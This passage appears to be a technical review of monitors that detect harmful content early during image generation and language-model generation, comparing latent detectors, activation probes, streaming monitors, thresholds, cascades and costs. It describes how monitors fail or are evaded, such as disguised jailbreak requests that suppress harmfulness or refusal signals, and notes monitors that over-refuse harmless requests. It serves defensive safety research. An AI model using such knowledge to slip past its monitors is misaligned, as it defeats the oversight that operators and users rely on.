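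The labels are stronger evidence that the detector's score mainly reflects how well it recognizes I2P prompts. Every I2P prompt was labeled harmful, whatever picture it produced. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same generator on I2P prompts sampled in the same way and found that only about 41% of the pictures were unsafe. If none of the COCO captions produced an unsafe picture, a perfect detector of unsafe pictures would have agreed with the labels on 41% of the I2P prompts and all of the COCO captions, for an accuracy of about 70%. In-Generation Detection scored 91%, so it must have flagged most of the I2P prompts whose pictures would have been harmless. The exact numbers depend on how strictly one judges the pictures.

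The classifier may be detecting the style of the prompts rather than harm. I2P prompts come from users of an online gallery of generated art, where prompts often include phrases like "octane render" and "8k", whereas COCO captions are plain descriptions of photographs. Testing the classifier on harmless prompts from the same gallery would show whether it relies on style. A text classifier trained on the same 2,800 prompts would show how much the predicted noise adds, but the comparison didn't include one.

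The researchers also tested whether the detector could identify the category of harm. At step 5, it correctly classified 94% of the harmless prompts, but no more than 67% of the prompts in any of the seven harmful categories. Guessing among all eight options would give 12.5%. The harmless prompts were probably easier because they came from a different collection, and the researchers reported this test only for step 5, so the gap may not show that the gist is readable before the details.

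A signal from the prompt can still be useful. The generator's text encoder represented the rewritten prompts differently from ordinary harmful ones, but they led to similar predicted noise. The detector may therefore catch a disguised request that a filter would miss. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this signal in a detector that compares the predictions with and without the prompt. They needed no examples of attacks to build it.

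To show that a detector responds to the picture and not just the prompt, researchers need prompts that sometimes produce a harmful picture and sometimes a harmless one. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, ran 7,640 prompts ten times each, with different random starting noise. An AI model labelled each picture, and people checked about a tenth of them. Of the pictures, 54% were unsafe. When the researchers ran I2P prompts the same way, 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture but only 32% of all the pictures were unsafe, so many prompts produced both kinds.

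The Wukong detector examines the latent at step 10, using parts of the generator that match regions of the picture to words. It scored an AUROC of 0.95 on the researchers' own data and 0.88 on I2P, while the best text filters scored 0.78 and 0.82. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the first step and peaked within the first ten steps.

These results are better evidence that a detector can read the picture early, because the labels describe pictures. But Wukong can still raise its score a lot by recognizing prompts that usually produce unsafe pictures. The decisive test would be to calculate AUROC separately for each prompt, which measures whether the detector ranks that prompt's unsafe pictures above its safe ones. A detector that uses only the prompt would score 0.5, because the prompt is the same for every picture. Liu and colleagues have the data to calculate per-prompt AUROCs but did not report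 them.

They give an example of how much the first step can matter. They began generating a picture of a girl covered in blood, then changed the prompt to a dog on grass after the first step. The finished picture still contained blood, though one example can't show how often this happens.

### Reading a rough picture

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, turn the unfinished latent into a rough picture and classify that. Their detector, FlowGuard, doesn't depend on the format of one generator's latents. Each generator gets its own small decoder, which calculates pixels as a weighted sum of the numbers z in the latent:

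$$\hat{x} = Wz + b$$

The result is blurry and its colours are slightly off, but large shapes remain recognizable. The researchers could train such a decoder on as few as 100 pairs of latents and pictures. A low-pass filter then removes the high frequencies, and a single classifier, shared by all the generators, classifies what is left. The filter should help because the frequency calculation shows that high frequencies contain mostly noise partway through generation. The researchers compared two filter settings, and the one that kept more detail worked better, so the classifier still needed some of the finer structure.

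The classifier was trained on pictures from five generators and tested on pictures from nine. People labelled the test pictures by looking at the finished versions. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at step 20 of 50.

| Generator | In training? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flux1 | Yes | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 90% |
| PixArt | Yes | 87% |
| Flux2 | Yes | 87% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 86% |
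| Zimage | No | 89% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 80% |
| SDXL | No | 74% |

The average is 88% for generators in the training data and 82% for the others. Accuracy was lower on two of the unseen generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, mainly because FlowGuard caught only about two-thirds of their unsafe pictures. False alarms were common too. Its precision and recall on PixArt imply that it caught 233 of 249 unsafe pictures but also flagged about 42 of the 200 safe ones.

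Accuracy improved as the pictures became clearer. The mean F1 score rose from 0.75 at the earliest steps to 0.95 at the end, where accuracy was about 94%. One would expect this steady rise from a detector that classifies the picture itself, whereas In-Generation Detection peaked early. With this detector, stopping an image sooner means relying on a less accurate result.

Part of the rise came from training the classifier on nearly finished pictures first, then on gradually noisier ones. When the researchers trained it at a fixed noise level instead, F1 peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49, even though the pictures were almost clean by then. As with the monkeys' face cells, a readout fitted to one stage can fail at another.

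Yang, Pan and colleagues report that FlowGuard improves F1 by more than 30% over existing detectors, but those detectors were designed for finished pictures, and the researchers did not retrain them on noisy ones. A detector can also get a fairly high F1 score without distinguishing safe pictures from unsafe ones. One existing detector flagged every picture and still scored 0.73 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.74 for FlowGuard.

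### What stopping early saves

Stopping a picture at step 5 of 50 avoids 90% of its denoising steps. Stopping at step 10 avoids 80%, and at step 20, 60%. Li and colleagues report that stopping early cuts generation time by more than 60% for the requests their detector blocks. On Liu and colleagues' hardware, Wukong reached a decision in about 1.9 seconds, while generating a whole picture and then checking it took over 10 seconds.

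Yang, Pan and colleagues report that FlowGuard's linear decoder also reduces the time to turn latents into pictures from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and the peak memory by more than 97%. But the time saved depends heavily on the set-up. Liu and colleagues measured only 0.46 seconds for a full decoding.

Stopping an image early doesn't necessarily make users safer, because an operator can hold back a finished picture until a filter has checked it, which isn't possible when a chatbot displays each word as it writes. The early detector mainly saves time and computing, so a fair comparison would test its accuracy against a filter for finished pictures. Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of such filters but did not test it against any.

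An operator may still need to check the finished picture, because one that passes a check at step 10 can turn out unsafe. Han and Lee compared the generator's estimate of the finished picture at each step with the actual result. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the estimate was above 0.90 in all their generators only once about 15 of 50 steps remained. An attacker who interferes with the process can also make the content unsafe midway.

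An early check suits generating a picture from a text prompt much better than editing an existing one. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that harmful content entered in the first few steps when the generator worked from a text prompt. When it edited a picture that the user had supplied, harmful content from that picture kept entering over most of the steps.

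Since part of the early signal comes from the text, some systems check the text separately. *InGuard* (2026) describes a system that suppresses unsafe content in the prompt's representation before generation begins, then uses a second detector to monitor the latents and stop generation if unsafe content gets through.

If the operator keeps the final check, Wukong's early check saves time overall only if it stops more than about 2% of requests. By Liu and colleagues' timings, a full run of 50 steps takes about 7.9 seconds without any filter. Wukong's check adds 0.12 seconds to each picture it allows and saves about 6 seconds on each one it stops.

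## Building an early warning on a language model

When a chatbot displays each word as it writes, a filter that checks the finished answer acts too late, and holding back the whole answer makes every user wait. A monitor that reads the model's activations or its partial answer could avoid both problems. Its usefulness depends on several design choices, starting with what it should detect.

### Topic, intent or outcome

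A probe learns to predict whatever its labels describe. For a message about getting into an office after closing time, the label could be the topic (locks and buildings), the intent (a break-in or lost keys) or the outcome (whether the model explained how to break in).

A topic label is crude but can work as a first step. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI systems in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier, which needs more compute, looks for harm only if it does. This saves less compute when harmless users often raise the same topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, notes that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble requests for help with defending software. For example, someone who asks how the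 2017 Equifax breach worked may be a student.

A probe trained to detect something broader than a topic can still respond to individual words. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations that might lead to significant harm, including medical questions as well as crimes. They removed training examples whose labels could be guessed from individual words, but their probe still classified a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. It no longer did so when they deleted "emergency".

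A prompt can also be malicious without getting a harmful response. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models. Of these prompts, 53% were originally labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the responses complied with a malicious request. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.5% of the 41,944 prompt–response pairs. Only 509 prompts got a harmful response from any model, and only 18 got one from all seven.

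These figures exaggerate the gap between intent and outcome. About 84% of the malicious labels came from two collections in which "malicious" meant an attempt to override the model's instructions, not a request for harmful information. But the differences between the models do not depend on those labels, and they show that nobody can label an outcome from the prompt alone. So a developer who wants to predict outcomes has to collect responses from the monitored model, and probably again after each update. Outcome labels also don't identify users who ask for something harmful and get a refusal, though an operator may want to know about them.

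One solution is to label requests and responses separately. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its model Beam. A language model divided long conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk. The researchers trained matched probes, some on these labels and others on a single label per conversation. They scored the probes with a version of the AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%.

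| Task | Trained on chunk labels | Trained on conversation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Find the harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Find the harmful assistance | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Find the conversations that contain harm | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Conversation labels are enough for an operator who reviews conversations afterwards, but an operator who wants to interrupt the model at the right moment needs the finer labels.

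All of these labels describe a gist. A monitor can stop a plan for a break-in without knowing whether the target is a bank or a warehouse, so it doesn't need a separate label for each. It only has to detect the break-in plan before the model gives usable instructions.

### What an early reading buys

If a model takes 30 ms to produce a token, a 1,000-token answer takes 30 seconds. The time a monitor gains depends mostly on how many tokens it waits for.

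| When the monitor reads | Compared with | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the layers | The last layer of the same pass | 15 ms |
| After 300 tokens | The finished answer | 21 seconds |
| After 180 tokens | The finished answer | 24.6 seconds |
| At the first token | The finished answer | About 30 seconds |

Reading a model's internal state at the first token gives about 2,000 times as much warning time as reading it halfway through the layers. If the model settles the gist in earlier layers than the details, that order therefore helps an overseer only if the same information is also available many tokens before the harm.

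The gains in the table are relative to the end of the answer, but harm can come much sooner. If the instructions for the break-in start at token 20, a warning at token 180 arrives 4.8 seconds after they begin. For an agent that runs commands on a computer, the deadline is the moment the harmful command runs, even if the model goes on writing for another minute.

### Where to read

A probe can read a model's activations as early as the prompt, before the model has written anything. Many probes read only the prompt's last token because the activations there can draw on everything before it, but those activations may not hold everything a monitor needs. McKenzie and colleagues compared several ways of reading a conversation and found that using the last token alone consistently performed poorly.

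A monitor that checks only the last token of a prompt can miss harmful intent that was readable earlier. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined disguised harmful requests that a last-token probe had missed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers could locate the original request inside the longer prompt in 87 of 250 cases. The probe's score reached 0.998 within the request but was only 0.174 at the end of the prompt. Undisguised requests still scored above 0.9 at the end.

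The contrast looks larger than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts with low final scores and compared those scores with the highest of several scores taken over each prompt. The result is still a good reason to score the prompt throughout, but using the highest score gives a harmless prompt more chances to set off an alarm, so the operator needs a new threshold.

Another option is to read the first words of the response, when the model may already have started to comply. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tested this with probes on the first few generated tokens and reported nearly perfect detection in seven models. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code meant the paper's empirical results were not supported, so the study no longer provides evidence that reading the first words works. That leaves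 the paper's theoretical argument that a check on the prompt can fail if an attacker makes the model's state look harmless at that point.

Better evidence comes from monitors that read the text of a partial answer. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with complete responses, then tested them on responses cut off at different points, scoring them by the area under the precision-recall curve. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full-response score. For four of the five, most of the gain over the prompt alone came within the first 10%. The best classifier, based on Llama Guard, scored 0.05 on the prompt alone, about 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with all of it. Guessing would score about 0.04 because harmful responses were rare.

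Llama Guard scored 0.05 because it was trained to classify text that includes a response. The prompts did contain useful information, since the other four classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on them. The researchers never ran a monitor that stopped answers, so they could not measure how much harmful text users would have seen. An operator can't schedule a check at 30% of an answer without knowing its length, though a probe like the ones Merzouk and colleagues trained could estimate how much is left.

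A monitor trained on partial answers can do better. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced the Streaming Content Monitor, which evaluates an answer as the language model writes it. The researchers trained it on 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for individual tokens. After seeing an average of 18% of the response, it scored above 95%, comparable to detectors that read the whole answer. In a 1,000-token answer, 18% is 180 tokens, or 5.4 seconds of writing.

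One early check is not enough, because an answer can change direction. In *Root Defence Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024) noticed that models sometimes refused a harmful request and then answered it anyway. They concluded that a monitor has to keep judging the answer as the model writes it.

Iris does this by scoring every token of the prompt and the answer. At the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, its first alarm in the 2,828 harmful test conversations came at these points:

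| First alarm | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| During it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

Iris's alarms were usually prompt but rarely came in advance. Some of the 279 early alarms may have been false alarms that happened to come before real harm. But when the researchers checked chunks that Iris had flagged despite their being labeled harmless, many did seem harmful, so the labels may have missed the start of some attacks. The first harmful chunk was often a request, and an alarm during a request can still come before the model has done anything. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, most of Iris's alarms came before the answer began.

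### Which layer to read

Reading an earlier layer saves only milliseconds, so a developer can choose whichever layers give the most accurate readings, often those near the middle. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of an 80-layer model after comparing layers on training data, and Kramár and colleagues also used a middle layer. Reflection AI tried three layers and found that the best one depended on the probe's design.

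*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how far activations pointed in a direction associated with harm, using 500 randomly chosen harmful and harmless prompts. The average for harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless prompts stayed near zero. This suggests that very early layers are a poor choice for an early warning. But a larger average doesn't necessarily make harmful prompts easier to separate from harmless ones, because activations can also become more spread out in later layers.

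Cunningham and colleagues avoided the choice by giving a linear probe the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. In a test on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, about 1.4% of attacks got past this probe, and more got past probes that read fewer layers. A probe that reads every layer has to wait for the last one, so it loses the entire 15 ms, but the better detection is worth losing so little time.

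### Training on answers that turn harmful

A monitor that scores every token is hard to train if each label applies to a whole conversation. Two answers may open with the same paragraph before one explains how to pick a lock and the other recommends a locksmith. If every token in the first answer is labeled "harmful" and every token in the second "harmless", the monitor learns to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, although nothing in it is harmful yet.

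Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the tokens. If z_t is the probe's score at token t, the weight of that token's error is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers set it to 1.

For example, suppose the probe scores a harmful answer at −3 near the start, −2 in the middle and 3 at the end, where positive scores mean harmful. The probe is right to treat the opening as harmless, but ordinary training would penalize it for this, giving an average log loss of 1.74. The weights put 99% of the emphasis on the last score, which reduces the loss to 0.07. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the emphasis on whichever token looks most harmful, which trains the probe to avoid false alarms.

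They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token could not set off an alarm. Each technique alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it only has to store one number.

How much data a probe needs depends on its design. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their examples and found that using more did not improve their linear probe. Iris, which has about 350,000 adjustable numbers and carries a memory from token to token, can learn more complicated patterns, and it was still improving at a million labelled chunks. With 10,000 chunks, it did no better than a similar probe without memory.

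A few examples from the intended setting can matter more than a large general collection. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations, then found that as few as 32 examples of the kind of data the probes would be tested on made a significant difference. The synthetic data was still useful even with 256 such examples.

### Combining scores over a long text

Averaging the scores of all tokens works well for short messages but can hide a harmful request in a long one. Suppose a 10,000-token file contains a 100-token request for help with an attack. If each token in the request scores 5 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.94, almost the same as for a harmless file. Taking the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens instead gives a score of 5.

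The maximum has the opposite problem, since a longer text is more likely to contain a token that looks harmful by accident. Kramár and colleagues measured both kinds of error on prompts of up to about a million tokens, having trained these probes and set their thresholds only on shorter prompts.

| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
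| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted towards important tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average is used with a simpler probe than the other three methods, so the way it combines scores may not explain all of its failures. The other three start from the same kind of network, so comparing them shows how much the way of combining scores matters. The researchers selected the fourth design for further tests.

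McKenzie and colleagues reached a different ranking on shorter conversations. Plain and weighted averages did best overall, and the highest 40-token average was competitive mainly on one set of medical conversations. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. But a request to attack a computer may take up only a few lines of a long file, so a developer should choose a method based on how long the text is and how much of it is harmful.

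Another solution is to train the probe on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained the weighted-average probe this way, and it missed only 1.3% of long attacks while flagging 1.2% of long harmless prompts. But training cost 22 times as much. The choice of design mattered more than luck in training. They trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points, and keeping the best version instead of a typical one reduced their overall error measure by 0.8 percentage points on average. A typical version of the best design scored 3.9 points lower on that measure than a typical version of the plain average.

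### Setting the threshold

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at the threshold an operator needs. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged above 0.91 on their test sets. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they tested as a monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither type of monitor was good enough to act alone where false alarms would directly affect users.

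The threshold should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. Under that rule, a lower threshold that catches another 10% of attacks is worthwhile only if it flags less than another 1% of ordinary requests. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions only 1/25 as much weight as those on ordinary requests, because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable.

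A monitor that reads continuously also needs a threshold set for whole conversations. If each harmless token had an independent 0.01% chance of causing an alarm, about 10% of 1,000-token conversations would set one off, and so would nearly every 100,000-token conversation. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the real rate would rise more slowly, but the error rate per token would still understate how many conversations would raise a false alarm. Reflection AI therefore chose its threshold by counting how many harmless conversations contained any alarm. It also set separate thresholds for requests and responses, because harmless examples of the two scored differently.

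A false positive rate also depends on which conversations are tested. At the same threshold, Iris flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations in its main test but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The main test deliberately included harmless conversations that were hard to distinguish from attacks. An operator needs the first figure to estimate how often the monitor will wrongly flag security professionals' conversations, and the second to estimate how often it will wrongly flag those of most programmers.

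### What a flag triggers

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the answer. *FreoStream* (2026) describes monitors that check each new token and block the answer at the first one they classify as unsafe. A single false alarm is then enough to end a harmless answer, and the paper lists excessive refusals on sensitive subjects among the main weaknesses of such systems.

A monitor can also intervene without stopping the answer. Zeng and colleagues used a classifier to score several candidates for the next token and had the model choose the safest, which avoids refusing the whole request. But the model may still give harmful instructions in safer words, so an operator would need to check the finished answer.

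When a request raises an alarm, the operator can often wait to see what the model does, because it may refuse or offer harmless help, leaving nothing to block. Reflection AI designed Iris for this situation. An alarm during the request can prompt the system to steer the model towards a safe response, and the score should fall if the model gives one. If the model starts to help with the attack, a second alarm can stop the response.

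The system can delay text slightly so that users don't see it before the monitor has judged it. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the start of an answer until the first check. At 30 ms a token, holding back 16 tokens delays the answer by about half a second. Reflection AI released each token only after Iris had scored it.

An alarm can also trigger a more careful check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring for models used inside the company: activation probes, a reviewer based on a language model, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and finally a human response. A false alarm from the probe then uses some extra computing but doesn't interrupt a conversation, so the first threshold can be much lower.

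### A cascade on a million requests

A cascade runs two checks. The first uses little compute and runs on every request, and the second uses more compute and runs only on requests the first one flags. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and each check detects 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 |
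| Flagged by the first check | 95 | 9,999 |
| Flagged by both, if their errors are independent | 90 | 100 |
| Flagged by both, if the second repeats 10% of the first's false alarms | 90 | 1,000 |

The first check flags 10,094 requests, so the second check, which takes more compute, runs on only about 1% of the traffic. If the two checks make independent errors, almost half of the final alarms are correct. If the second check repeats even a tenth of the first's false alarms, only 8% are correct. This overlap barely changes the number of harmful requests caught, but it produces ten times as many false alarms.

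The second check can't recover the five harmful requests that the first one missed, so the first check needs a low threshold. If lowering it raised detection to 99% and false positives to 5%, the second check would have to examine about 50,100 requests. If the two checks' errors were independent, the second would catch 94 harmful requests and raise 500 false alarms. The operator could reduce the false alarms by making the second threshold stricter.

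Two monitors that read the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes, but a probe may make different ones because it reads activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores on attempted attacks agreed less with those of a separate language-model classifier than the scores of two such classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and one of the classifiers together also let fewer attacks through than the two classifiers together.

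That is encouraging, but the comparison used attempted attacks. The million-request example depends on how often both checks wrongly flag the same harmless request, and we can't infer this from their scores on attacks. An operator can measure it by counting how many of the harmless requests flagged by the probe are also flagged by the second check.

Researchers also disagree about which requests to send to the second check. Cunningham and colleagues send those with high scores. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low, and send the cases in between. McKenzie and colleagues send those closest to the probe's median score. This worked well on their test sets, where half of the conversations were high-stakes, but it would be a bad choice for the service above. With only 100 harmful requests in a million, the requests near the median would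 almost all be harmless, while most of the harmful ones would have scores near the top.

### What the systems cost

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a network with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear probe on all of these numbers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

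Anthropic's first published system of this type, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used only separate classifiers. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, measuring compute on a scale where the older approach is 100.

| System | Computing cost | Real requests refused |
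|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design uses about 1/40 as much compute as the single classifier. Part of the saving comes from the cascade, but a newer, more efficient classifier cut compute to about a third by itself. The researchers ran the last design on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, which would have refused 0.05% of all requests. In a million requests, that is about 55,000 checks and 500 refusals. If only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

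The second stage combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. A confident mistake by the probe therefore carries over into the final decision, so the two stages are not independent in the sense of the million-request example. The combination still stopped attacks better in the researchers' tests.

People hired to attack the final system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier. This suggests that the final system, which uses much less compute, is not dramatically worse, but there were too few successful attacks to show that it is harder to break.

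Google DeepMind's probes have a similar cost advantage. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their selected probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much as using a language model to check each prompt. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they also tested as a monitor, missed the same share of attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts. The probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, while Flash missed 14%.

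A cascade of a probe and Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The margins of error overlapped, so the cascade may not be more accurate, but the saving is too large to be due to chance. The work contributed to probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The probes in the study read only the user's input, so they can't catch harm that first appears in the answer.

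Iris reads both, and running it slows the server slightly. Reflection AI measured the slowdown on a server with four graphics processors and 64 simultaneous users. When Iris shared one of the processors, the server produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 ms. Giving Iris a fifth processor reduced the loss in throughput to 0.6%, but this meant using 25% more processors for nearly the same output, so output per processor fell by about 20%.

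Iris, a probe, detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The gap nearly disappeared when the task was only to flag conversations that contained harm somewhere, with Iris catching 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than Iris at low false positive rates. A probe like Iris is therefore most useful for finding the moment when a long conversation turns harmful, while a language model may work better on isolated requests.

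## Testing whether an early warning can be relied on

A probe can do well on its developers' test set and still fail on requests from real users. It may have learned to recognize the test set's topic or style instead of harm. It may also identify a harmful request correctly without predicting how the model will respond. A probe can have a good AUROC despite any of these problems, so each one needs its own test.

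### Same gist, different details

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) uses a pair of requests that share a topic and a format. One asks for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair weaknesses in how software checks users' identities, and the other asks for one that teaches attackers to exploit them. The harm depends on the tutorial's purpose, but a monitor that detects only the topic will flag both requests or neither.

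A model's activations can contain more than the topic. Li and Harris took the layer-16 activations for the last token of the attackers' request and pasted them into the developers' request. The model began, "I am not capable of providing tutorials", but then outlined how developers could repair the weaknesses. A random change of the same size did not have this effect. In this one example, the difference between the two requests' activations affected refusal without changing the topic.

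Sometimes the request doesn't contain the deciding detail. A burglar and an owner who has lost the keys may both type "How do I get into an office after closing time?" No probe can tell them apart until the conversation reveals more.

Tests of excessive refusal provide the harmless half of such pairs. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means stopping a program. Chatbots now handle these questions well. Llama-3-8B refused only 4.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts in Li and Harris's tests, and the six models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) came close to perfect scores on the classic tests of excessive refusal. Probes can do much worse. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts as malicious. An operator therefore can't assume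 that a monitor will classify a prompt correctly just because the model handles it correctly.

An ordinary test set may not reveal this problem. Suppose a detector recognizes only the topic. It scores harmful requests above all harmless requests on other topics, but it can only guess between requests on the same topic. If a tenth of the harmless test requests share a topic with the harmful ones, its AUROC is

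$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

If a detector recognizes only the gist of a request, and all the harmless examples have the same gist as the harmful ones, its AUROC is 0.5. So an AUROC that falls sharply as the harmless examples become more like the harmful ones is a warning sign. The most direct test is to give the detector matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and count how often the harmful one gets the higher score.

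*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes one way to build such pairs. A generator writes two prompts about the same topic. The harmless prompt asks for facts, history or an explanation, while the harmful one asks for something like propaganda, incitement or targeted manipulation. The target mix is 40% clear, 40% borderline and 20% mixed cases. The researchers used these prompts to teach models when to refuse, but similar pairs could test a probe. The wording has to vary in both the harmless and the harmful prompts, so that a probe can't pass by detecting a word such as "persuade".

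### A correct reading and a different outcome

A probe can also classify a request correctly without predicting how the model will respond. Li and Harris studied language models that skip some of their layers to save computation. They trained a probe at each layer to read the last token of the prompt, and the probe at layer 16 of 32 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946. They then changed whether a single later layer ran while the model processed the prompt. When the prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the model refused if layer 21 ran and wrote the report if it didn't. With another prompt, the model normally skipped layer 20 and complied, but it refused when they made that layer run.

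The layer-16 reading must have been the same in both cases, because later layers don't affect the prompt's activations at layer 16. No change to the threshold or the training data could have let this probe predict which answer the model would give.

Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a later layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal once. Another 170 refusals did not change.

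Skipping many layers had a much larger effect. On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests, the ordinary Llama model gave harmful answers to 8% of the requests, and a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth gave them to 42%. FlexiDepth skips layers only in the second half of the network, so a layer-16 probe could have kept working normally while harmful answers became about five times as common. Li and Harris's system, SafeDepth, learns to choose which layers to run based on safety as well as speed, and it reduced the rate to 30%.

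Skipping layers did most of its damage while the model read the prompt, before it started to write. When the researchers restored all of FlexiDepth's skipped layers only during reading, harmful answers fell from 42% to about 10%. Restoring them only during writing reduced the rate to 36%. A probe on a later layer might therefore have predicted the outcome better, and waiting for that layer would have added only milliseconds.

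The early reading is still useful. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored as dangerous at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer, and these are the cases an overseer would want to catch. However, the model doesn't always refuse when its activations show that a request is harmful.

One explanation is that moving a probe by a few tokens can change what it measures. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The researchers also shifted the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. Shifting them along the direction for harmfulness changed the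 answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the direction for refusal usually left it at "No".

*HARC* (2026) reports that some disguised requests succeed by suppressing the harmfulness signal and others by suppressing the refusal signal, in both cases before the model writes anything. A harmfulness probe may catch the attacks that suppress refusal but miss those that suppress harmfulness, so developers should report results separately for each type of attack.

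In a reasoning model, a probe that predicts refusal can mislead until just before the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tracked a refusal score through the written reasoning of several models. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. A monitor that read the score halfway through would have predicted a refusal, but the model complied.

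The score may partly measure harmfulness. The researchers trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to distinguish refusals from answers or harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the heads that lowered the score did affect behaviour, since disabling 3% of the attention heads reduced the share of successful attacks to below 10%.

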